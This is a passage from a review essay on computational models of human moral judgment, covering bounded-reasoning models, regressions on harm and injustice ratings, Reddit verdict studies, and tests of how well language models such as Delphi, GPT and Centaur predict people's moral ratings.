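where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and $p$ is at least 1. If all three equal 1 and a person can afford a cost of 120, they can look 11 steps ahead with a breadth of 10, but only two steps ahead with a breadth of 40.

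Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as different ways to use this budget, and they call their descriptions of the theories caricatures. Utilitarians consider many people at moderate depth. Contractualists consider few people at great depth and judge an option by how it affects whoever does worst. Rules save effort by eliminating some options before anyone evaluates them, and virtues are trained habits that require no looking ahead.

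Their worked example is an online community with two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links the two sides. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately, but they also cause resentment, which spreads through the network. The table shows the total value of each option, with numbers closer to zero being better:

| Steps the moderator looks ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
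|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector and ends up about 0.32 worse off than necessary, a loss that Kanwal and colleagues call *moral regret*. A moderator who lumps the connector together with the extremists makes the same mistake however far ahead they look, because they can't sanction one without the other. The numbers depend on parameters that the researchers chose for the illustration, so the example proves that limited reasoning can reverse a decision, but not that this happens often.

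Levine and her colleagues treat adding up welfare as a shortcut to an agreement, while *Bounded Morality* treats contractualism as a shortcut for adding up welfare. *Bounded Morality* also implies that two people with identical values can disagree because one considers more people and the other thinks further ahead. Kanwal and colleagues haven't fitted their model to human judgments either. It has a similar problem with flexibility, because researchers could explain many answers by choosing a suitable network, budget and set of welfare terms after seeing the data.

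One way to compare the theories is to make a problem easier and see whether people's answers move closer to one theory's ideal than to another's. The study of health proposals did something like this with charts. When a chart displayed the sums, participants became more likely to choose the proposal with the highest product, which is evidence against treating a plain sum of welfare as the ideal. But the relationship terms in *Bounded Morality* could include a penalty for inequality, and with a suitable penalty the sum selects the same proposals as the product.

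## Do a few moral dimensions predict judgments of everyday acts?

The models described so far predict judgments from the structure of a situation, such as how many people die or what would happen if everyone joined in. Many everyday acts, like skipping a cousin's wedding or reading a partner's messages, have little structure of that kind. Other psychologists therefore start from a few qualities that any act can have to some degree, such as how harmful or unfair it seems.

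In a typical study, participants rate how wrong an act is, often from 1 to 7, and also rate it on each quality. A regression then finds the weights that best predict the first rating from the others:

$$\text{wrongness} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{harm} + b_2\,\text{injustice} + b_3\,\text{impurity} + \dots$$

If $b_2$ is 0.45, an act that scores one point higher on injustice, and the same on everything else, should score 0.45 points higher on wrongness. A formula with five qualities has only six numbers, but it leaves much of the judgment to the participants, who must first read the story and decide how harmful or unfair the act is.

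### One quality, five or seven

The shortest list of moral dimensions has harm as its main entry. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) proposes that people compare an act with a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. The better the match, the more immoral the act seems. Negative feelings and norm violations also play a part in the theory, but a smaller one. Harm here means harm as the judge perceives it, so people can see a victim in a story that researchers wrote to be harmless.

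*Moral foundations theory*, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, has five main foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers usually test it with a questionnaire about people's values or with standard sets of vignettes that each describe a violation of one foundation. A purity vignette might describe someone eating pizza off a corpse.

Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, object that the foundations overlap too much to be separate mechanisms. In data from the theory's own proponents, the loyalty and authority factors correlate at 0.88, while loyalty items have an average loading of only 0.54 on the loyalty factor. That comparison is unfair because single questions are noisier than the underlying factors. Still, a correlation of 0.88 means the two foundations share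 77% of their variance, so the questionnaire barely distinguishes them.

The questionnaire also may not measure morality. *Values in Context* (2024) suggests that the foundations may predict which side people take on an issue better than they predict whether people see their position as a moral conviction.

The longest of the three lists comes from *morality as cooperation*, the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa developed a questionnaire for its seven parts: family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. A central criticism in Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory* is that the rival theory's five foundations have no separate place for three of these: obligations to kin (family), returning favours (reciprocity) and respecting what others already possess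 (property).

These are common subjects of everyday conflict, so the list is promising. But a questionnaire about values measures people rather than acts, and nobody seems to have tested whether the seven parts predict the wrongness of individual acts better than harm or the foundations do. *MoVa* (2025) includes a prompt that makes a language model mark which of the seven a text involves. Those marks could serve as features in such a test, but they would also need to show whether the act upholds or violates each part, since stealing a wallet and returning one both involve property.

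### Rating the same acts on rival qualities

In *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment*, Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018) compared harm with the other qualities on the same acts. They defined harm narrowly, as causing pain or reducing someone's wellbeing, and measured injustice separately, by how unjust, unfair, selfish and dishonest the act was.

In their first study, 155 Americans each described a wrong they had recently seen or heard about. Five qualities (injustice, harm, impurity, disrespect for authority and disloyalty) explained 59% of the variance in how wrong the offences were. Injustice had a standardised weight of 0.48, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in injustice went with a rise of 0.48 standard deviations in wrongness. Harm had a weight of 0.29, and the other three added nothing detectable. Because participants had been asked for wrongs, the average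 offence scored 5.81 out of 7 for wrongness. The study therefore provides little evidence about what separates wrong acts from acceptable ones that also cause suffering, such as jailing a criminal.

The later studies used ten acts, two for each moral foundation. The table shows six of them, as 251 Americans judged them:

| Act | Variance explained | Weight of injustice | Weight of harm | Weight of impurity |
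|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog in the head | 56% | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Hiring only people of one's own race | 56% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Burning the national flag in private | 79% | 0.65 | −0.18 | 0.37 |
| Cursing one's parents to their face | 53% | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Eating one's dog after it dies naturally | 64% | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Consensual sex between adult siblings | 64% | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.59 |

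Across the ten acts, the five qualities explained an average of 62% of the variance in this sample, 52% in another American sample and 44% among 414 Greek students. Perceived pain and suffering mattered most for the cruel acts and hardly at all for the two purity cases, which suggests that harm in this narrow sense isn't the only ingredient of moral judgment. The results don't clearly support five separate foundations either, because injustice predicted condemnation of nearly every act in all three samples, while disloyalty contributed little to condemnation even of the two acts meant to be disloyal.

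These percentages measure something different from the ones for trolley dilemmas and queues. Each regression covers a single act, so it explains why some people condemn the flag burner more than others do, not why people consider kicking a dog worse than cutting off one's family. Piazza and colleagues also analysed the ten acts together, but they let each act and each participant have a separate baseline, which absorbs much of the difference in severity between acts. In the sample shown in the table, one extra point of injustice went with 0.45 extra points of wrongness, compared with 0.32 for impurity and 0.13 for harm. In Greece, the coefficient for disrespect for authority (0.15) was slightly larger than the one for harm (0.10).

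The injustice score averaged four questions and the harm score two, while authority and loyalty had one question each. Averaging more questions removes more noise, and when predictors overlap, a regression tends to give more weight to the less noisy one. This may explain some of injustice's lead over harm. The researchers also fitted and scored each regression on the same answers, but with only five predictors and at least 200 people per act, this can't have inflated the later percentages much.

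### What Reddit's users condemn

The Reddit forum provides a test on acts that no psychologist wrote. Yudkin and colleagues calculated a condemnation rate for each post, which is the share of verdicts that blamed the poster, with each comment weighted by its upvotes. The average was 31%. They then compared the rates for different types of dilemma, using only posts whose author had committed the act in question:

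| Type of dilemma | Average condemnation |
|---|---|
| Cheating in a cooperative or trusting situation | 45.3% |
| Deliberate dishonesty | 43.2% |
| Passing judgment on someone | 42.7% |
| Intentional harm or offence | 39.2% |
| Unintended harm or offence | 34.7% |
| Doing something the other person disapproves of | 32.7% |
| Having an inappropriate private feeling | 28.1% |
| Not doing what the other person expected | 23.6% |

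Users condemned dishonesty more than intentional harm. This may not count against a theory based on harm, because the forum contains little outright cruelty, Yudkin and colleagues did not control for how serious each act was, and lies can also hurt people.

The differences are reliable, but knowing a post's type does little to predict how that post will be judged. The published effect sizes imply that the condemnation rates of posts within a type have a standard deviation of 36 to 41 percentage points. Even if half of all posts belonged to the most condemned type and half to the least condemned, type would explain only 7 or 8% of the variance between posts. Most posts belong to types nearer the middle, which lowers this figure. Posts can belong to several types, and combinations might predict better, but the paper doesn't report how much of the variance all 29 types explain together.

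Some of the remaining variance is noise. When other participants judged 5,090 of the posts, usually three or four per post, their verdicts correlated with Reddit's at 0.59. Much of the rest must depend on details that the type leaves out, such as what the other person did first. Those details are hard to extract. Stagkos Efstathiadis and Paulino-Passos (2022), in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, predicted at most 62% of the posts' verdicts correctly with an early language model that read the text itself.

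Yudkin and colleagues also checked whether their types simply duplicated the moral foundations. Using a dictionary of words associated with each foundation, they found that the three types of unfairness correlated with the fairness foundation at between 0.20 and 0.29. Deliberate dishonesty, violations of privacy, betrayed secrets and unmet expectations did not correlate above 0.1 with any foundation.

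The use of a dictionary may partly explain this. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, an earlier study of the forum, also used a dictionary, and *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) repeated its analysis with a trained text classifier. In posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness was prominent according to the dictionary, but only loyalty was according to the classifier. A weak correlation between words and dilemma types is therefore poor evidence about the foundations themselves.

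### Relationships and the people judging

More than 80% of the Reddit posts mention an identifiable relationship, such as a mother, boyfriend or manager. The closeness of that relationship predicts the type of conflict. Unmet expectations are more common between people who are close, while rudeness and reporting someone to an authority are more common between people who aren't. Yudkin and colleagues didn't measure how much closeness changes the verdict on the same act.

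Experiments can do this by changing only the relationship. In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment*, participants judged the same kinds of wrong involving parents, superiors, colleagues or a salesperson. They judged wrongs involving parents least severely and those involving a salesperson most severely, and no other difference between the groups was significant. The test statistic implies that the relationship explained about 5.5% of the variance in their judgments.

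*Does it matter who harmed whom* asked people in six countries how wrong it was to physically harm someone, and varied whether the person who caused the harm and the victim belonged to the participant's own group. Those two group memberships, social distance and the participant's country together explained 13% of the variance. Adding each participant's general tendency to judge harshly or leniently raised this to 41%. Within the 13%, country probably mattered most. Chinese participants' ratings were about 16 points below Brazilian ones, whereas changing who harmed whom moved ratings by about 6 points at most when distance was at its reference value.

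On Reddit, verdicts may also depend on the poster's gender. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found that men were 35% more likely than women to receive a negative judgment in one relationship forum and 46% more likely in another. But men and women may post about different situations. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) matched similar posts and found no gender bias in the forum that Yudkin and colleagues studied.

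The commenter's identity could still matter. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) reports, from 36,163 posts, that bias towards one's own gender or age group predicts verdicts. If men favour men and women favour women, the two effects can cancel out in a post's total while making individual verdicts harder to predict from the act alone.

### Does a rating of harm already contain the verdict?

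The highest percentages of variance explained in this literature come from studies in which the same person rated both an act's qualities, such as harm, and its wrongness. Suppose each rating is just the person's dislike of the act plus independent noise with a quarter of the dislike's variance. The harm and wrongness ratings would then correlate at 1/1.25, or 0.80, and harm would "explain" 64% of the variance in wrongness without influencing it.

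The wording of the questions can make this worse. Piazza and colleagues point out that "harmful" and "cruel" often imply that an act is wrong, and that one of Schein and Gray's studies counted theft and adultery as forms of harm. Piazza and colleagues' own measure has a similar weakness, since anyone who calls an act unjust has largely condemned it already. They report an analysis without the word "unjust", but "unfair" and "selfish" aren't neutral either.

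Three studies in *Representations of moral violations* found that political orientation and analytic thinking predict both how harmful and how wrong people consider an act. We would expect this if both ratings expressed a single attitude, but also if seeing more harm in an act led people to condemn it more.

Defenders of the harm account reply that people perceive harm quickly and intuitively, and don't invent it afterwards to justify a verdict. However, Schein and Gray's theory includes a "dyadic loop", in which seeing harm makes an act seem immoral and seeing an act as immoral makes people look for a victim. If this loop exists, the correlation between ratings of harm and immorality combines both effects and can't show how large either one is.

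Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, found that the link between disgust and condemnation often disappears after controlling for perceived harm. But statistical controls don't separate perceived harm from judged wrongness. If harm ratings were partly a second measure of wrongness, controlling for them would weaken almost any other predictor in the same way.

More specific questions help a little. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, perceived harm to other people accounted for 25% of the variance in how strongly participants moralised health behaviour. Perceived harm to oneself and to society had no detectable effect. General disapproval alone should have raised all three ratings, although when ratings overlap, a regression can attribute nearly all of the variance they explain to one of them.

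A better approach is to ask people about the targets of harm rather than the act. Womick and colleagues asked how vulnerable various targets are, including the environment, the police and religious figures or symbols. Across eight studies, these beliefs helped to explain disagreements between liberals and conservatives, and experimentally changing the beliefs changed moral judgments. This is much stronger evidence that perceived harm affects moral judgment, but it doesn't show that harm accounts for most of it. Views about whether the police are vulnerable may also express political loyalty.

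*Folk Moral Objectivism* varied whether killings and stabbings were unjust, for example by presenting a stabbing as a punishment. In all three analyses, perceived injustice predicted whether participants regarded the act as objectively wrong, but perceived pain and loss of wellbeing did not. However, the physical act stayed much the same, so pain had less opportunity to affect the judgments.

*Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others* varied the action, its target and whether it was intentional. But it measured perceived harmfulness partly by how angry the act made people, so the predictor partly measures disapproval.

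A third option is to get the features from a source other than the person judging. Ochoa (2022), in *Template matching and moral judgment*, translated vignettes into simpler structures based on the connotations of their words, without losing much information. This avoids asking the person judging how harmful the act is, although the connotations of a word like "betray" already include disapproval. In the Reddit study, separate readers labelled some of the posts, and a classifier trained on those labels labelled the rest. Some labels, such as "overreaction", still contain a judgment, but the commenters didn't supply them.

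The table compares the percentages by where the predictors came from:

| Judgments | Source of the predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled wrongs (Piazza and colleagues) | The person judging | 59% |
| One act at a time (Piazza and colleagues) | The person judging | 30–79% |
| Health behaviour (*Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*) | The person judging | 25% |
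| Physical harm (*Does it matter who harmed whom*) | The story and the participant's country | 13% |
| Wrongs in four relationships (*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment*) | The story | 5.5% |
| Reddit posts, if each had one type (Yudkin and colleagues) | Other readers and a classifier | At most 7–8% |

Predictors that didn't come from the person making the judgment explain far less. Circularity is probably one reason, but the studies also differ in other ways. The two experiments changed only a few features, and the Reddit labels record the kind of act but not its seriousness.

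To measure the effect of circularity directly, researchers could have one group rate the pain and unfairness of several hundred ordinary acts and another group rate their wrongness. They could then fit the weights on some of the acts and predict the average wrongness of the others. Two groups from the same culture might still share a dislike of certain acts that affects both sets of ratings, so researchers would also need to change the amount of pain or unfairness in some of the stories and check that the same weights predict the new wrongness ratings.

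## How much more do large language models predict?

The regressions on harm and unfairness required people to read and rate each story first. A large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text, can work directly from the story's text. It can therefore serve as a benchmark for compact models of written cases, as a small neural network did for the Moral Machine. That network predicted only about one percentage point more of people's choices than a formula with 22 parameters. If a language model predicted new judgments much better than any compact model with the same information, the gap would show how much structure the compact models miss.

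### Early results and what replaced them

Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi, a language model, on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Jin, Levine and colleagues tested it in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) on 148 cases in which someone might break a rule. Most of the cases came from the studies of queues and of Hank's neighbour's property, and the rest concerned an invented rule against "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp.

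Jin and colleagues expected a model to do better if it followed the steps that contractualist theories attribute to people. In their method, *MoralCoT*, a general-purpose model called InstructGPT first answers questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. It then gives a verdict based on those answers.

| Predictor | Accuracy | F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
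| Always "no" | 60.8% | 46.0 | – |
| Delphi | 61.3% | 48.5 | 2.92 |
| Delphi, with extra training data | 62.2% | 58.3 | 1.34 |
| InstructGPT | 64.4% | 53.9 | 1.59 |
| MoralCoT | 66.1% | 64.5 | 3.20 |

A predictor must recognise both the acceptable and the unacceptable cases to get a high F1 score, so one that always answers "no" scores badly. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-likelihood of people's answers, and lower is better.

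Delphi did hardly better than a program that always answers "no", and in nearly all of its mistakes it rejected exceptions that most people accepted. MoralCoT had the best F1 score, but its accuracy exceeded InstructGPT's by only two or three cases out of 148 and varied by more than that across four wordings of the same prompt. Its probabilities were very poor. Its cross-entropy was higher than the 0.69 that results from predicting 50% for every case, so it must often have given a high probability to the wrong answer.

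InstructGPT also did little better than chance on the question about the rule's purpose (40% correct, compared with 37% for random guessing). The extra questions probably helped by making the model more likely to answer "yes", which doesn't require contractualist reasoning.

The property cases allow a rough comparison between language models and a compact model. MoralCoT's F1 score on them was 70.7, barely above the 70.6 from always answering "no". The formula that weighs the stranger's offer against the price of the damage correlated at 0.935 with approval, though it was fitted to those answers. Even so, the answers had a simple structure that the language models of 2022 did not capture.

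Researchers now mostly test general-purpose models instead of specialised ones like Delphi. Many newer models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, without needing a list of questions. But Jin and colleagues put their 148 cases online, so a newer model's training data may include the answers, and a high score would be hard to interpret.

Another early result looked much stronger. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. For *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026), Dillion, Liu and colleagues collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 Americans. The correlation with these people's average ratings was 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.97 for an August 2025 version of GPT-5, which corresponds to 94% of the variance in the averages.

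### What a correlation of 0.97 measures

Much of that 94% may come from obvious cases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini for 30 of the 2023 scenarios, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). People's averages form two widely separated groups. The 16 good acts, such as helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy road, all average between 2.4 and 3.4, and the 14 bad acts, such as shaking a crying baby, between −3.5 and −2.0.

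With a gap that wide, a predictor that only sorted the acts into "good" and "bad" would correlate at 0.99 with people's average ratings, the same as GPT-4o-mini. Within each group, GPT-4o-mini's correlation is much lower. Calculated from the published averages, it is 0.56 among the bad acts and slightly below zero among the good ones. Each human average covers nearly 200 people, so sampling noise can't explain much of the drop.

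Telling from a sentence whether an act is good or bad is an achievement, and no compact model can do it unless someone codes the sentence first. But compact models try to explain finer differences, and a correlation across obvious cases is almost no evidence of how well a model predicts those. The 144 newer scenarios include 72 from the 2023 collection, so they probably have the same problem to some extent.

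Correlation also doesn't measure whether the ratings are at the right level. GPT-5 had the highest correlation in the 2026 study, but a smaller model, Qwen-3-32B, had a lower mean squared error (0.57, compared with 1.00). Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI models predicted how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with average ratings from 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good acts too high and bad acts too low. Rescaling the predictions could correct a uniform exaggeration, but it couldn't put similarly good acts in the right order.

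### Rewording the test

Language models may also have seen the test scenarios, or people's ratings of them, in their training data. Schröder and colleagues checked this by changing a few words in each of the 30 scenarios so that the meaning changed but most of the text didn't. They then asked 374 people and four models to rate either version. Three of the pairs show what happened:

| Act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
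|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |

Across all 30 pairs, the models' correlations with people fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.46–0.64. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning.

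Dillion and colleagues object that many of the new sentences make little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. Participants did find the reworded scenarios more confusing, and they disagreed more about them. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. Controlling for confusion and disagreement reduced the difference to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant. But the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so thirty pairs are too few to rule out a large remaining effect. GPT-4o-mini also rated the sentence about rightfully convicted prisoners five points too high, though that sentence isn't confusing.

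The 72 coherent variants they wrote themselves are a better test. These changed how much an act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the act was intentional. Correlations were between 0.89 and 0.95 on the variants, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals, and the average error barely rose. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the difference in results comes largely from the sentences. Language models can evidently predict judgments of scenarios that weren't in their training data, but they can get the verdict wrong when it depends on one word and the rest of the sentence strongly suggests the opposite.

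### From averages to individuals

The 2026 study also used 36 questions about family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which polls representative samples in 32 countries. The data came out in August 2025, after the two models tested, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, were trained. This was the fifth round of the survey, so the models could still have learned from earlier rounds.

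| Answers to predict | Model | Correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| US averages, original scenarios | Four models | 0.97–0.98 | 94–96% |
| US averages, reworded scenarios | Four models | 0.89–0.95 | 79–90% |
| Averages over all 32 countries, family questions | GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 46% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.52 | 27% |
| Averages per country, family questions | GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 36% |
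| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.50 | 25% |
| Single people's answers, family questions | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 8% |

The largest drop is between the scenarios and the family questions, which don't require the models to distinguish one country from another, so weak knowledge of other cultures can't be the whole reason. The family questions probably have fewer answers that nearly everyone finds obvious, and different models rated the scenarios.

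Accuracy varied a lot between countries. GPT-4.1's mean squared error was between 0.25 and 0.31 in the five countries where it did best, and between 0.59 and 0.84 in the five where it did worst. Both GPT-4.1 and Llama did well for the United States and Italy and badly for France and Japan. But Llama's best results included India and South Africa, while GPT-4.1's worst included Denmark, so the errors don't follow a simple division between Western countries and the rest.

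To predict individuals' answers, Dillion and colleagues gave Llama the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of residence of 16,000 respondents and asked it to answer as each of them. The correlation of 0.28 probably overstates how well this worked. It pools all 36 questions, so a model could get a positive correlation by giving everyone the same answers, as long as those answers reflected which statements are popular. It is unclear how well Llama could distinguish between two people answering the same question.

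Simulated people also agree with one another more than real people do. When Schröder and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini the original question about prisoners ten times, its answers had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 2.19 among people. Researchers often treat a model's repeated answers to the same question as a sample of a population, which makes the population look nearly unanimous.

Dillion and colleagues had models directly estimate what share of people would choose each rating, or what the mean and standard deviation would be. These estimates generally came closer to the real distributions than 500 repeated answers did. Across the 144 scenarios, GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated at 0.53 with the real ones, so they accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in how much people disagree. Its stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the size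 of its errors in predicting the average rating (−0.02).

### Centaur and its rivals

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to predict individual choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Their paper *Centaur* (2024) later appeared in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

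Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a collection of established cognitive models. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the answer a person chose, while the cognitive models gave about 57%. Centaur predicted better than the cognitive model in 30 of the 32 types of experiment for which the full results list both.

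Much of Centaur's advantage may come from the information it receives, so the advantage may not show that compact models miss a great deal. Centaur's prompt includes everything the participant has done so far in the experiment, so it can adapt to that person. The cognitive models used one set of fitted parameters for everyone. Some of them also learn from earlier trials, but a model of risky choice with shared parameters can't adjust to a participant who likes risk.

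Binz and colleagues examined this in two tasks, one about gambles and one about choosing between sooner and later rewards. Given a participant's earlier answers, Centaur exceeded the estimated noise ceiling, which assumes that each answer depends only on the question. When it predicted each answer without them, it only matched the cognitive models, at roughly half of the ceiling. Centaur's lead in those tasks therefore came from the participant's earlier answers. Such answers would also help a lot in predicting moral data, since most participants in the fishing-hook study never changed their answer.

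None of the experiments in these comparisons was about morality. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on a moral decision-making task that was absent from its training data. They report that it predicted people's choices well, but on that task they compared it only with other language models. On Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios, Centaur's answers had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, while those of Llama, without the extra training, had a correlation of 0.64. Centaur's training on millions of answers about gambles, memory and learning seems not to have improved its predictions about unusual moral cases.

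Nobody seems to have published the comparison that would settle how much compact models miss in written moral cases. This comparison would give a language model and a compact model the same descriptions, without earlier answers from the person whose judgments they are predicting, and test both on cases that neither had seen. The compact model would also need a way to get its features from the text. Otherwise, the comparison would not separate the ability to notice what matters in a story from the ability to weigh it.

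Binz and colleagues also checked whether Llama had memorised descriptions of the experiments. If a model knows a text by heart, it needs only the first few words before it can predict the rest almost perfectly. Its total log-likelihood then falls at the start and quickly levels off. They fitted the curve

$$f(x) = -A\,(1-e^{-Bx})$$

to each description, where $x$ is the position in the text and a large $B$ means that the curve levels off early. No experiment passed their threshold for suspicion. This rules out word-for-word memorisation fairly well, but a model could also have learned an experiment's results from articles that describe it in other words.

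### Matching verdicts and judging for the right reasons

A model can predict people's verdicts without responding to the considerations that led to them. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations.

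They describe three obstacles to measuring moral competence. A model may produce only a facsimile of moral reasoning. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations, some of them nonmoral, that vary with context. And people around the world hold different moral views, so a test can't rely on a single set of correct answers. They recommend combining adversarial tests, designed to expose a facsimile, with confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence of competence.

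The distinction matters even if the only goal is accurate prediction. A model that associates "campaign to release prisoners" with justice will predict people's verdicts correctly until someone changes "wrongfully" to "rightfully" in the description. According to UAB, a co-author's university, the paper says competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) studied one case, in which a physician learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two samples of people (125 and 742) and five language models rated the physician's character and possible motives on six-point scales.

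The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with those of the smaller human sample at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation was based on only four averages, though, and obscured some large differences. One model, for example, rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically and still reached 0.92.

The motives differed more. This table shows how ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent:

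| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People rated the whistleblower's character and sense of duty higher, but they also suspected more hostility. They didn't rate the whistleblower's desire to help any higher, whereas all five models did. In four of the models, suspected hostility was also less closely related to the character rating than it was among people. These correlations are between ratings given together, so they don't show how people or models reached their verdicts. But a researcher who used the models to study why people admire whistleblowers would get a misleading answer, even though the models' verdicts matched people's well.

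The simulated respondent's age also had little effect on the models' ratings. When Wu and Dreher specified it, a difference of almost 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points.

In other tests, models' answers depend on things that should be irrelevant. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that language models consistently favour inaction in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes". In a set of cases where the majority answer is usually "no", this tendency would raise a model's score even if the model had no moral competence.

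Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments, and so may not test the moral reasoning that real use requires. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues add that researchers rely too heavily on prepackaged scenarios. Whoever writes the scenario has already picked out most of what matters, so the model has much less to notice on its own.

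*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades models' reasoning instead. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as considerations a good answer should mention or advice it should avoid. As a check, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55), so scores don't simply depend on which verdict an answer reaches. Larger models didn't reliably score higher, and neither did models with better results in mathematics, coding and science.

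This comes closer to measuring competence, but it grades what a model writes about its reasoning. A model can write a thoughtful list of considerations and still base its verdict on something else. A more direct test would be to change one consideration in the story and check whether the model's verdict changes as people's do.

### Turning predictions into readable models

A language model that predicts well doesn't yet explain anything, since nobody can work out a theory by inspecting billions of parameters. Schröder and colleagues cite this as one of the main criticisms of Centaur, and O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reports similar doubts among cognitive scientists. There are two main ways to get an understandable explanation from such a model.

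One approach is to look inside the model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that a weighted sum of a model's internal activations can identify which moral foundation a text involves, particularly in the middle layers. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model or people use it to reach a verdict.

The other is to use the model's predictions as a guide to a better formula, as Agrawal and colleagues did with their neural network. Binz and colleagues tried this by hand before the automated version described earlier, on the same type of task. People choose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, liked them.

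The researchers first had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the participants' choices and describe their strategies in words. In one strategy that was new to the researchers, the person picks the product that more experts like and, if there is a tie, follows the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this strategy predicted choices better than the three in the original study, but its AIC of 181.7 was still far above Centaur's 72.5.

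They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new formula didn't. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but with the approval of a more reliable expert. So they replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average. If $x_1$ to $x_4$ are 1 for each expert who likes the product and 0 otherwise, starting with the most reliable expert, the product's value is

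$$v = \sigma\left(x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_3 + \tfrac{1}{8}x_4\right) + (1-\sigma)\,(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$$

The first bracket favours reliable experts and the second counts all experts equally. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the second and third like product B. The earlier formula always predicts B, but the new one predicts A for people whose $\sigma$ is above 0.8. With $\sigma$ and a noise parameter fitted to each participant, the AIC fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. Centaur's score evidently includes no penalty for its 70 billion parameters, which makes the formula's better score more striking.

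Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings. The formula doesn't support that contrast. Collecting the terms gives

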